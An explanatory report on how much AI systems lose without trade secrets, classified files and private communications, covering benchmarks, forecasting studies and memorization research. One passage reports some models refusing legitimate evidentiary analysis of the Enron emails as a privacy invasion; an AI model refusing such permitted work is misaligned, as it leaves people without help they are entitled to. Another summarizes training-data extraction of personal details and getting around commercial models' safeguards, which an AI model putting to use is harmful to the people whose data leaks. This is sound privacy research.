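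Independent discovery fits that timing better. Laboratories start from the same published research, hire people with the same training and buy similar chips, so they are likely to have similar ideas at about the same time. Some developers publish their methods, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. A follower also knows that a result is possible and has fewer dead ends to explore. Epoch AI's data are consistent with this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on its index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

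Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It resembles reverse engineering a competitor's product, but requires only asking the stronger model many questions. The developer can forbid this in its terms of service, but it cannot sell access to a model without revealing its outputs. Distillation would also explain why a competitor could need much less computation.

*Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of office tasks by the software company Atlassian. It compared a Meta model with 70 billion weights to a distilled version, which had received further training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The distilled version did better on ten of the 14 tasks, and its score for software engineering questions rose from 0.11 to 0.27 out of 1. Its score for recalling facts from Atlassian's internal pages rose only from 0.10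 to 0.12. Distillation passed on some of the stronger model's skill but not these facts, which the stronger model did not have either.

It is unknown how much each of the three contributes to the catching up. The larger gap on private tests could mean that followers copied the leaders' visible behavior without all of their underlying ability, but training on public test questions would produce the same pattern. Companies without authorized access to the leaders' recipes are usually less than a year behind, so lacking these secrets has delayed them but not kept them out of the industry.

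User feedback may be harder to copy than other trade secrets. Nathan Lambert predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed laboratories could pull ahead in one area, possibly by training models directly on feedback from their users. A laboratory needs a popular product to collect this feedback, so a rival that learned the method from a former employee could still lack the data.

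### How models do without company data

Tests of models on private company material should show how much the missing data hurts performance. But the private tasks often differ from the public ones in other ways, so a lower score has more than one possible cause.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a test of software engineering with 1,865 problems. Of these, 731 use public code, 276 use code from 18 private codebases that the researchers bought from startups, and 858 are kept hidden for later checks. In each problem, the model receives a whole codebase and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It edits the files, and the researchers run tests to see whether the change works and breaks nothing else. The correct solutions average 107 lines of code across four files.

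The models did much worse on the commercial code. With its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the commercial ones. However, the comparison may not be fair, because the commercial problems probably had a spending limit of $2 each, while the 41.8% result had no such limit. Public results with the limit are far lower. Deng and colleagues do not state whether it applied to the commercial problems, but four of the six models they tested on those problems appear in the public results only with the limit.

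| Model | Public, main result | Public, $2 limit | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | not reported | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not reported | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | not reported | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 4.9% | 3.6% |

All six models' commercial scores are lower than their results with the limit, by between a fifth and a half. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the size of the gap matters more here than the scores.

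Missing training data may not explain much of the gap. Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licenses require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms, expecting this to discourage commercial developers from training on them. If they were right, the models had seen neither set of code and the gap must have some other cause. Otherwise, the models may have remembered parts of the public projects. Success rates also varied from one public project to another, from below 10% for every model to above 50% for some models. The comparison covered only 11 public and 18 commercial codebases, so the startups' code may simply have been harder to work with.

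The models could also open every code file while they worked, so they lacked only whatever familiarity they would have gained by training on the code. An experiment on the public problems suggests that instructions matter more. The researchers normally gave the model detailed requirements and the names that the new code had to use. Without these, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Part of the drop came from tests that rejected valid solutions for using different names. Still, information about what customers expect from software often stays in private documents.

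The Atlassian test isolates missing facts much better. Wang and colleagues collected about 9,700 examples, mainly from the company's internal pages and from use of its AI assistant. They gave six models only the instructions and the question, without retrieval. The models had to explain internal company acronyms in 600 questions and recall facts from the internal pages in about 1,000 others. Another model scored the answers from 0 (completely wrong) to 1 (completely right). The best score was 0.20 on the acronyms and 0.18 on the facts.

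The same models did well when the task did not depend on private knowledge. All six scored above 0.8 for the relevance of their summaries and the coherence of their writing, although these scores are not directly comparable with those for correctness.

Difficult reasoning is unlikely to explain the low scores, since explaining an acronym is easy for anyone who has seen it explained. The pattern across models also suggests that the data was missing. On acronyms, a model with 70 billion weights got the best score, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, did no better. By contrast, when the models had to translate ordinary requests into the search language of Jira, Atlassian's project-tracking product, accuracy ranged from 9% for the smallest model to 54% for GPT-4o. Atlassian publishes the documentation for that language, so a stronger model could have learned more of it.

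A weakness of the test is that GPT-4o wrote most of the reference answers, graded many of the results and was one of the six models tested. People checked only the answers with low confidence scores. Mistakes in the reference answers could have lowered all the models' scores, but probably not from near 1 to 0.2. In a separate task about Atlassian's software development, the graders found invented content in 76% to 91% of the models' answers. A model that lacks a company's facts may therefore give a confident wrong answer instead of stating that it lacks them.

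Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should continue training models on their own data, although placing the right documents in the model's context is another option.

A third test, *IndustryCode* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures skills more than facts. It has 125 problems, divided into 579 smaller steps, made from closed production code in industries such as finance, aerospace and chip design. Some of the problems use MATLAB, a language common in engineering, or Stata, a statistics package. Companies and research groups write much of the code in these languages, so public text probably contains less of it than of Python code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 68.1% of the steps and 42.5% of the full problems.

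The best models did better in MATLAB than in Python, but they should have done worse if a shortage of public examples were the main obstacle. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 72.8% of the MATLAB steps and 61.8% of the Python steps, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 77.9% and 59.7%. Several weaker models did worse in MATLAB, as expected, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which solved 27.9% of the MATLAB steps and 49.5% of the Python steps. The stronger models may be better at applying what they know from one language to another. But the problems differed by language, so the MATLAB ones may just have been easier.

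The Stata results mean very little. Every model's Stata score is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that the test had only six Stata steps. The overall score is a simple average of the scores for the four languages, so the Stata steps together count as much as all the Python steps.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to missing specialist data. Syntax errors made up 32.8% of the failures, misunderstandings of the question 30.2% and invented content, such as functions that do not exist, 19.6%. Only 8.4% were reasoning errors. A model that has seen too little code of a certain kind would be expected to make syntax errors and invent functions. Misunderstandings are harder to interpret because the researchers made the problems more difficult, partly so that models could not rely on memory. They added stricter mathematics and more complicated links between modules. They did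 not test the same models on public code of equal difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the 31.9% that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to solve was due to missing data.

On average, the models solved 62% of the steps in finance and business problems but only 34% in semiconductors and microelectronics. A shortage of public chip-design code is a plausible explanation, since semiconductor firms were among those that told Cohen and colleagues that they relied heavily on secrecy and lead time. But the test contained only four semiconductor problems, all in C++, and chip design may also be harder.

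## Classified information and how much it adds

Governments keep secrets for much the same reasons that companies do, but classified information, unlike a trade secret, does not have to be worth money, as long as officials judge that a leak would do harm. The argument from missing information looks strongest for contests between states, since governments classify their files on war plans, codes and weapons. How much an AI system loses without these files depends on how many contain something a rival would want, and on whether people who read them judge events better than people who don't.

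### How classification works

The United States publishes more about its secrecy system than most countries do, so most of the available numbers are American. President Obama set the rules in December 2009 with Executive Order 13526, which was still the governing order in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Officials choose one of three classification levels based on how much a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The table lists the levels and the number of officials who had authority to classify information up to each one. The numbers come from the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the system.

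| Level | Expected damage from a leak | Officials authorized up to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | damage | 4 |
| Secret | serious damage | 963 |
| Top Secret | exceptionally grave damage | 694 |

These 1,661 people, in 19 agencies, make original classification decisions, which are the first judgments that a piece of information needs protection. They record their decisions in classification guides, which everyone else in the agency uses to decide what to mark and at what level.

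People with a clearance who can't make original classification decisions can classify only derivatively, by carrying an existing marking over into a new document. Suppose an official decides that the range of a new radar is Secret. An engineer who quotes the range in a memo has to mark the memo Secret, and a colleague who repeats it in a reply has to mark the reply Secret too. This produces several classified documents that all contain the same secret.

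The official who first classifies information also sets a date for declassifying it. The agency that classified it can release it earlier, the president can order its release, and any American can ask the agency to review it. People with a clearance also need a work reason to see each file at their level. Under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon designs are secret from the moment someone creates them.

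### How much there is and who can read it

The last detailed government-wide count that is easy to interpret covers fiscal year 2016, which ended that September. According to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017), agencies made 39,240 original classification decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one.

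The number of original classification decisions fell to its lowest since records began in 1980, down from more than 230,000 a year a decade earlier (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). The federation, a nonprofit that follows government secrecy, warned against reading much into the fall. Agencies report these figures to the last digit, but the Federation of American Scientists (2016) describes them as estimates. In 2017 original decisions rose and derivative ones fell, and it was unclear what either change meant.

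In *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*, Bradley (2018), then director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), suspended the count of classification decisions while the office looked for a more accurate method. ISOO's report for 2024 still gives no figure. Bradley's memo also ended the government-wide cost estimate, which had reached $18.39 billion in fiscal 2017, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). ISOO still collects some cost data. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, but the office cannot tell how much of the variation is due to bookkeeping.

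The 55 million total is far higher than the number of secrets, because it includes each repetition of the same fact. The 39,240 total may be too low, because one line in a guide can cover a whole category, such as every test result for a missile. Still, the gap between the two suggests that most classified writing restates a much smaller body of protected facts.

The number of people with clearances is also uncertain. In 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information, and 1.3 million of them held Top Secret clearances, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022). *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives a total of about 5.4 million for October 2022, but that includes people eligible for sensitive posts and not for classified information.

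Being eligible for classified information is also different from having access to it. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) charts both for the Pentagon, excluding four of its intelligence agencies. From the same series, ClearanceJobs estimates that roughly 5.5 million people were eligible in early fiscal 2026, including some who had left, and that only 2.2 to 2.4 million were in posts that use classified information. These figures deserve a wide margin of error, since GAO checked 305 official statistics on clearances and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete.

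So many people can read classified text that some of it ends up in public. WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 State Department cables in 2010, fewer than half of them classified, and web crawlers could have collected them. In 2024, three organizations and one individual told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had found possibly classified papers in their possession.

### Over-classification

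Officials have an incentive to classify too much, because leaving a sensitive document unmarked may end their career, while marking a harmless one Secret usually has no consequences for them. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said in 2004 that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. That was his impression, and no one has audited a random sample of the whole system, but most of the partial evidence also suggests that too much is classified.

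Government employees can formally challenge a marking. Unredacted reports 721 challenges in fiscal 2017, and the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reports that 8% succeeded, which would be about 58. Outsiders who appealed to a panel of several agencies did far better, and the panel upheld the agency's decision in full only 7% of the time. The success rates differ partly because appeals typically concern older documents that a historian or journalist badly wants, and the panel counts as disagreeing if it releases even part of one. Neither group is a fair sample, so the true rate of over-classification could lie almost anywhere between the two success rates.

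In 2016 agencies reviewed about 102 million pages of historically valuable records and declassified 44 million, or 43%. Many of those pages were properly secret when they were written, so the figure reflects the passage of time as much as mistaken classification. Agencies also reviewed their 2,865 classification guides and cancelled 221 that were not needed.

In its latest inspections, in fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34%. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which is little evidence of whether the content deserved protection. The inspectors also found problems in eight of the nine classification guides they reviewed. Three of those eight gave no specific reasons for classifying or left the decision to whoever was using the guide. One agency reported creating hundreds of classified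 documents, but most were replies to emails or forwarded copies. The office's director, Michael Thomas, told the president that over-classification was a longstanding, systemic problem and that much of the government's information was still on paper.

The Pentagon now wants software to do some of this work. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports on a memo that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, issued on October 5, 2026. Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment. If the trial works, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which until now only designated officials could make. In an August notice, the Air Force had cited outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent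 over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

It is unclear what the 140 million pages are waiting for. If they are waiting for declassification review, the backlog equals about 16 months of work at the whole government's 2016 pace. At 500 words a page, the pages hold about 70 billion words, equal to between 1 and 2% of the text in Olmo 3's training mixture.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabeling, but he also saw a danger in faster release. An adversary can sometimes combine declassified pieces that are harmless on their own into something sensitive, so a system that judges each document separately could release all the parts of a secret.

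Much of the classified archive is repetition and routine mail, so its size is a poor measure of how much information outsiders lack. The same is true of the world's email. The value of the remaining classified material depends on what someone wants to know.

### Secrets and mysteries

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had chaired the US National Intelligence Council, distinguished secrets from mysteries in *Peering into the Future* (1994), an essay in Foreign Affairs. A secret is a concrete fact that someone knows and hides, such as how many missiles of a certain type the Soviet Union had. A spy can steal it or a satellite can detect it. A mystery is a question that nobody can yet answer. Nye's example was whether President Boris Yeltsin would be able to control Russian inflation a year later, which a spy couldn't have found out because Yeltsin himself didn't know. Gregory Treverton,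 who later chaired the same council, makes a similar distinction between puzzles and mysteries, and adds that collecting more information may not make a mystery clearer.

Classified files can therefore resolve secrets but not mysteries, although they may contain facts that help someone estimate the likely answer to a mystery. For example, knowing the true size of Russia's currency reserves in 1994 would have helped a little in forecasting its inflation.

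Intentions can be secrets or mysteries. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two sites. If the attacker has already chosen the north, the target is a secret, and a stolen order would reveal it. If the attacker plans to choose by tossing a coin on Thursday morning, the target is a mystery until then, and a spy on Wednesday can learn only that there will be a coin toss. Leaders also change their minds, so even a stolen plan is evidence only of what someone intended on the day of the theft.

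### Analysts with secrets against outsiders without them

Measuring how much classified access adds requires two groups to answer the same questions, one with secret files and one without, and this is rarely done. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that American intelligence agencies do not systematically score their own estimates, let alone compare them with anyone else's.

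The best available comparison of forecasts made with and without classified information came out of a tournament. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded five teams to find better ways of predicting world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers who worked from public sources. Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for their own analysts on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability, so a price of 70 for a share that pays 100 points means a 70% chance.

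In the tournament's third year, between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, 139 questions ran in both the volunteers' tournament and the analysts' market. Seth Goldstein, who managed the program for IARPA, and his colleagues compared the results using the Brier score. It squares the gap between the probability given to each possible answer and what happened (1 if that answer came true, 0 if not), then adds up the squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always gives 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The volunteers' best method scored 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the analysts' market at 0.23. On yes-or-no questions, that is roughly the difference between always giving the right answer 73% and always giving it 66%.

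The winning method combined the latest forecasts from a selected group, giving more weight to volunteers with a good record, relevant expertise and certain psychological traits. It then moved the resulting probability closer to 0 or 1. This adjustment makes sense if the forecasters have different evidence. If ten people each put the probability of yes at 70% for separate reasons, their evidence as a whole supports a probability above 70%.

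The popular version of this result is that amateurs using the web beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. It dates to November 2013, when David Ignatius wrote in The Washington Post that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then, and they do not know which data Ignatius had seen.

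Goldstein and his colleagues found something narrower, as *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) explains. The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market for some of its volunteers, and it did about as well as the analysts' market, so most of the 34.7% probably came from a better way of combining forecasts. The volunteers' plain average was notably worse than the analysts' market.

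The researchers also chose the winning method from about 20 candidates after seeing the results, so its good performance is partly luck. This is less of a concern because several of the project's other methods came within 2% of the winner.

The scoring may have favored the volunteers too. The rule averaged each forecast over the days a question stayed open, and a question closed early if the event happened. A high initial guess therefore earned a very good score over a short period if it was right, and if it was wrong, the error could be averaged out over months. The volunteers who gave probabilities directly had a reason to exploit this, but the traders in both markets did not.

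The company has confirmed that no group in the comparison consisted only of "superforecasters", the project's name for the top 2% of its volunteers. The closest substitute is a result from the following year, when a market made up of superforecasters did about as well as the winning method. Together, the two results suggest that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts, but the questions were different in the two years.

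Comparing the two markets is the fairest test of classified access, because both groups used the same mechanism. People with only public sources did about as well as people who also had secret ones. Taken at face value, this means classified access added nothing measurable. But the analysts may have been worse forecasters and the secrets made up the difference, or few of them may have looked up the relevant files. A reader who commented on the review noted that analysts chose their own questions and may have treated the market as a break from work.

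An average over 139 questions would also hide the cases where a secret matters most. Suppose documents on the classified network settled five of the questions, and the market's error on those five fell from 0.23 to 0. The market's average would improve by less than 0.01, too little to notice. The government also had to be willing to show the questions to thousands of volunteers, so they could not have included one about where a particular submarine was. The result is good evidence for questions about public events such as elections, ceasefires and sanctions, but weak evidence for questions like the submarine's location.

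A second study examined what analysts do with classified material once they have it. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner took 41 classified reports that the intelligence agencies regarded as high quality, turned the reports' predictions into 99 questions, and put the questions to the same analysts' market. Classified reports seldom give numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. These five also gave their own probabilities before and after reading. The table shows the average distance between each forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect.

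| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.302 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 0.371 |
| Report's view, updated for later events | 0.394 |
| Report's view, as the readers understood it | 0.416 |

The market did best, and Stastny and Lehner argued that its method was responsible, because its lead did not grow when it had more time to pick up later news. Both sides had access to classified information, though, so comparing them does not show how much that access helped. After reading the reports, people who already followed world affairs for a living made more accurate forecasts in 113 cases and less accurate ones in 91, a split that chance could easily produce. A good classified report made little difference to the odds they gave.

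The psychologist David Mandel argued in a 2019 reply that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts, rather than with the reports. Readers who forecast well on their own also drew accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two scores across the five readers, so they had probably read their own opinions into the text. Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts were not significantly worse than the market's. Stastny and Lehner published a response. The dispute over method is hard to settle with only five readers, but Mandel's calculations also show no clear benefit from the reports.

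### The secrecy heuristic

One reason classified material could fail to help is that people trust it too much. Travers, Van Boven and Judd tested this in three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014). In the first, people making foreign policy recommendations gave more weight to information that the researchers described as secret. In the second, people rated the same real government documents higher in quality when the researchers labeled them secret instead of public. In the third, people judged others' national security decisions more favorably when those decisions were supposedly based on secret information.

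A classified label is some evidence that information is valuable, since governments do hide important things and an intercepted order is often better evidence than a newspaper column. But letting the label replace a judgment of the content is a bias, and over-classification makes it more harmful by putting the label on ordinary material. A co-author of a white paper on government forecasting, commenting on the review by technicalities and colleagues, suggested that this bias may make groups of cleared analysts less accurate in some cases. Nobody has shown that it did so in the 2013–14 comparison.

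Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because fewer people can check a claim. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Part of the case came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile weapons laboratories. German intelligence was holding him, and the American analysts who relied on his account could not question him. The agencies were wrong despite their extensive access to classified sources, even though the answer was a secret in Nye's sense, because Iraqi officials knew it.

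### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

The months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 are the best recent case of secret information making a difference. Commercial satellite companies sold pictures of the Russian camps, and people along the railways posted videos of trains carrying tanks, so anyone could see that Russia was assembling an army capable of invading. It was much harder to tell whether Russia would invade, because President Vladimir Putin could have been using the army only to extract concessions. Russia had also massed troops on the border in the spring of 2021 and then pulled many of them back.

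On December 3, 2021, The Washington Post reported that US intelligence had found Russian plans for an invasion of Ukraine with up to 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. In the following weeks, officials released more intelligence, including a claim that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. On February 18, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and Russia did so six days later.

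A hypothetical example shows why the secret evidence was so informative. Suppose an observer gives invasion a 20% chance and thinks a bluffing leader would gather the same army as one who meant to attack. Seeing the army then leaves the chance at 20%. Now suppose the observer obtains a planning document that is 16 times as likely to exist if the invasion is real as if it is a bluff. The odds of invasion rise from 1:4 to 4:1, or 80%. More satellite pictures of tanks would not have had that effect, however many the observer collected.

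Other governments looked at the same army and reached a different conclusion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to be monstrous and thought Russia had other options. The French reasoning was sensible and correct about the cost, but it led to the wrong conclusion because Putin's own estimate, which was hidden, was different.

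By then newspapers had been printing the American conclusions for weeks, and a person or an AI system with web access could have read them. The evidence behind them stayed classified, so outsiders had to decide how far to trust a government that had been wrong about Iraq. Many discounted the warnings. The secrecy heuristic would predict the opposite, so a source's record can evidently outweigh the appeal of secrecy.

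The same agencies were bad at predicting what came next. American officials expected Kyiv to fall quickly, perhaps within days, but it held. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had been wrong to question the Ukrainians' will to fight. Their will to fight was closer to a mystery. No file in Kyiv or Moscow held the answer, because it depended on what millions of people would do once the shooting started, and most of them didn't know themselves. American intelligence seems to have understood Russia's plans quite well, but those plans were based on the same mistake.

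### Where classified access helps

Classified access is most useful when someone already knows the answer, public evidence fits several possible answers, and the answer will stay true long enough to use. A submarine's patrol area, the date on an attack order, the lowest terms a negotiator may accept and a missile's real range all meet these conditions. Reading more public text is a poor substitute for access to such facts, although outsiders can sometimes work them out from open sources.

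Classified information helps much less with forecasting elections, the length of wars, the survival of governments or economic growth. The 2013–14 comparison suggests that, for forecasts of public events over a few months, good methods for combining ordinary judgments matter more than access to secret files. An AI system that forecasts such events from the news would probably gain little from classified files, and could do worse if it gave extra weight to anything marked Secret.

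Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japan's target was a secret that intercepted messages could reveal, but no intercept could show who would win. American codebreakers knew that Japan would attack a place it called AF, and suspected this was Midway, an island base in the Pacific. They had the base report, in plain language, that it was short of fresh water, and soon afterwards intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water. Knowing the target let Admiral Chester Nimitz send his three available aircraft carriers to the right part of the ocean. Japan lost four carriers, three of them within minutes, after American dive bombers searching for the Japanese fleet arrived while most of its fighters were busy with an earlier attack.

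## Private communications

Before the Battle of Midway, American codebreakers learned Japan's target from radio messages, not from a copy of the war plan. Messages often reveal what formal documents leave out, because the two have different readers. A company can later be held to its contracts and board minutes, so these record decisions but little about how people reached them. An email or letter usually goes to one or two people the writer trusts, and may include what the writer intends, doubts or fears.

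In September 2017 the founders of OpenAI were arguing over who would control a for-profit company they planned to set up. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman to say he feared that Musk would end up with absolute control over a very powerful AI, and that he couldn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to Altman. OpenAI's public statements from that time contain nothing like this. A rival who read the email would have learned that the founders distrusted each other, and might have tried to hire one of them. The email became public in November 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, about seven years after the negotiation ended.

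Private mail can also contain facts that would embarrass someone, such as an affair or a hidden debt. Whoever has these facts can threaten to publish them, even if they are unrelated to the contest.

Private messages aren't always more honest than formal documents. People bluff, flatter and joke in them. A founder may tell her partner that she will never sell for less than $5 million and then sell for $4 million.

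### What a buyer's mail is worth

Of these facts, a negotiator's limit is the easiest to value in money. Suppose a seller has an item that cost 60. The seller knows only that the buyer's limit, the most they would pay, is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. The seller names one price, which the buyer accepts or rejects.

At a price p, the chance that the buyer accepts is (100 − p)/40, so the seller's expected profit is (p − 60)(100 − p)/40. This is highest at a price of 80, where the seller makes 20 half the time and nothing the other half, or 10 on average. A seller who has read the buyer's mail charges exactly the buyer's limit and always makes the sale. The profit is then the limit minus 60, which averages 20, so reading the mail is worth 10 on average.

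Half of that gain comes from buyers with limits above 80. At a fixed price of 80, they keep the difference between their limit and the price, which averages 5 over all buyers, but a seller who knows the limit takes all of it. The other 5 comes from sales to buyers with limits below 80, who would not have bought at the fixed price.

The seller in this example already knows how buyers' limits vary, which someone could learn from a large collection of old negotiations. That knowledge helps the seller avoid mistakes such as charging 90, which would make only 7.5 on average, but it can't raise the expected profit above 10. To earn more, the seller needs information about this particular buyer. A message that revealed only whether the buyer's limit was above or below 80 would let the seller charge 80 in the first case and 70 in the second, for an average profit of 12.5.

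A buyer who suspects that the seller is reading their mail can mislead the seller. If the buyer writes to a colleague that they will pay at most 65 and the seller believes it, the seller will charge 65 and make a profit of 5.

### Private mail that became public

Large collections of private mail rarely become public. The one researchers have used most comes from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after an accounting fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission investigated Enron and later released a set of its employees' emails. The raw collection has 619,446 messages from 158 employees, according to *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models* (2022), and people now send that many emails worldwide in under a fifth of a second.

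The Enron emails entered training corpora through The Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets. The developers of GPT-Neo, an early family of open models, used The Pile. Other private mail has reached the open web, where crawlers could have collected it. Hackers published the emails of Sony Pictures executives in 2014, and WikiLeaks published those of John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, in 2016. Courts release some emails as evidence. Historians publish the letters of famous people, usually long after their deaths, and thousands of Charles Darwin's letters are online.

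A model can learn from such collections how people write when they don't expect strangers to read their messages, such as how employees raise a worry with a manager or avoid putting something in writing. This probably also helps a model understand private mail that someone puts in its context. *Scout* (2025) had language models read the Enron emails as evidence, summarizing them and looking for unusual behavior and links between people. The prompts included background on the investigation. Some models recognized the files as private emails and treated the analysis as an invasion of privacy, so *Scout* used Hermes 3, which performed the tasks well.

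The private messages that have become public reveal little about other people's affairs. The Enron emails come from 158 people at one company more than 20 years ago, and their plans for the energy market are long out of date. Most of the other collections became public only after a theft, a lawsuit or the writer's death, so they are unusual as well as old. The Podesta emails were more timely because WikiLeaks published them in the last weeks before the 2016 US election, but voters and rival campaigns could read them well before a developer could have trained a model on them.

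### Personal details that models memorize

Models sometimes memorize private details word for word. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) was an early test of this on real data, the Enron emails. The researchers had already found that models memorized made-up secrets planted in training text, but the results might have been different for real ones. Many Enron employees had emailed social security or credit card numbers. The researchers trained a separate small model on the mail of each of these employees and recovered some of the numbers within hours. A real attacker would probably need longer, because the researchers had the models on their own machines and could test many guesses at once. Extraction is also easiest from a model trained on one person's mail, because a single number makes up a much larger share of its training text.

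*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) describes a more realistic test of GPT-Neo models trained on all of The Pile. The researchers collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron mail. They left out Enron's own addresses, which combine first and last names in a fixed pattern, so a model could guess them without having memorized them. The models reproduced some of the remaining addresses when prompted with the words that came before them in the original email, but did much worse when prompted with the owner's name.

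*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (January 2026) measures two kinds of memorization separately. In verbatim memorization, a model completes a detail after reading the exact text that precedes it in the training data. In associative memorization, it supplies the detail from other information about the person, such as a name. The models showed associative memorization in about 0.1% of cases or fewer. At that rate, a model would get about three of the 3,238 addresses right.

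A model's ability to repeat a private email word for word is of limited use to a spy, because someone who can supply the exact words before a secret often has the email already. A model may also produce a memorized detail with nothing to connect it to a person. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) gives examples of addresses that an older model, GPT-2 XL, had memorized. One Enron address appears at the start of an invented passage about people turning to religion.

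*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that larger models memorize more and that models memorize more of the text that is repeated in their training data. Researchers have also got around the safeguards of commercial models and extracted memorized text. But in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights on data that contained personal details, and found that how often a detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether they could extract it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own mail therefore can't assume that something an employee mentioned once is safe from extraction.

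These experiments all concern people whose details were in the training data. A model that can complete an Enron employee's address has no such information about someone whose mail was not in its training data, and can at most guess at their affairs from public information.

### Conversations with AI assistants

People now also confide in AI assistants, and their developers already hold these conversations. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in February 2026. By December the number had passed 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report.

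Most of what users type into ChatGPT is not very intimate. Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities used software to classify messages for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), and put 1.9% of them under relationships and personal reflection. But users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9% came to some 340 million. That figure also leaves out private information in other kinds of request. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter reveals a plan to quit before their employer knows, and a founder who asks how to answer an offer may type in the lowest price she would accept.

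*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers and concluded that all six used users' chats for training. The current rules for personal accounts are in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reviewed Meta's rules in November 2025.

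| Company | Can users refuse? | What the company may still use after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, but training is on by default | Conversations on which the user gives feedback; sessions in a program for sensitive cybersecurity work |
| Anthropic | Yes, through a privacy setting | Conversations on which the user gives feedback; chats flagged for safety review |
| Google | Yes, by turning off a setting called Keep Activity | Conversations on which the user gives feedback; anonymized data made from chats |
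| Meta | No, except by not using its chatbot | Does not apply |

OpenAI and Anthropic have separate terms for business customers, and OpenAI doesn't train on those customers' data unless they opt in. A price list therefore has less protection in an employee's personal account than in the company's account.

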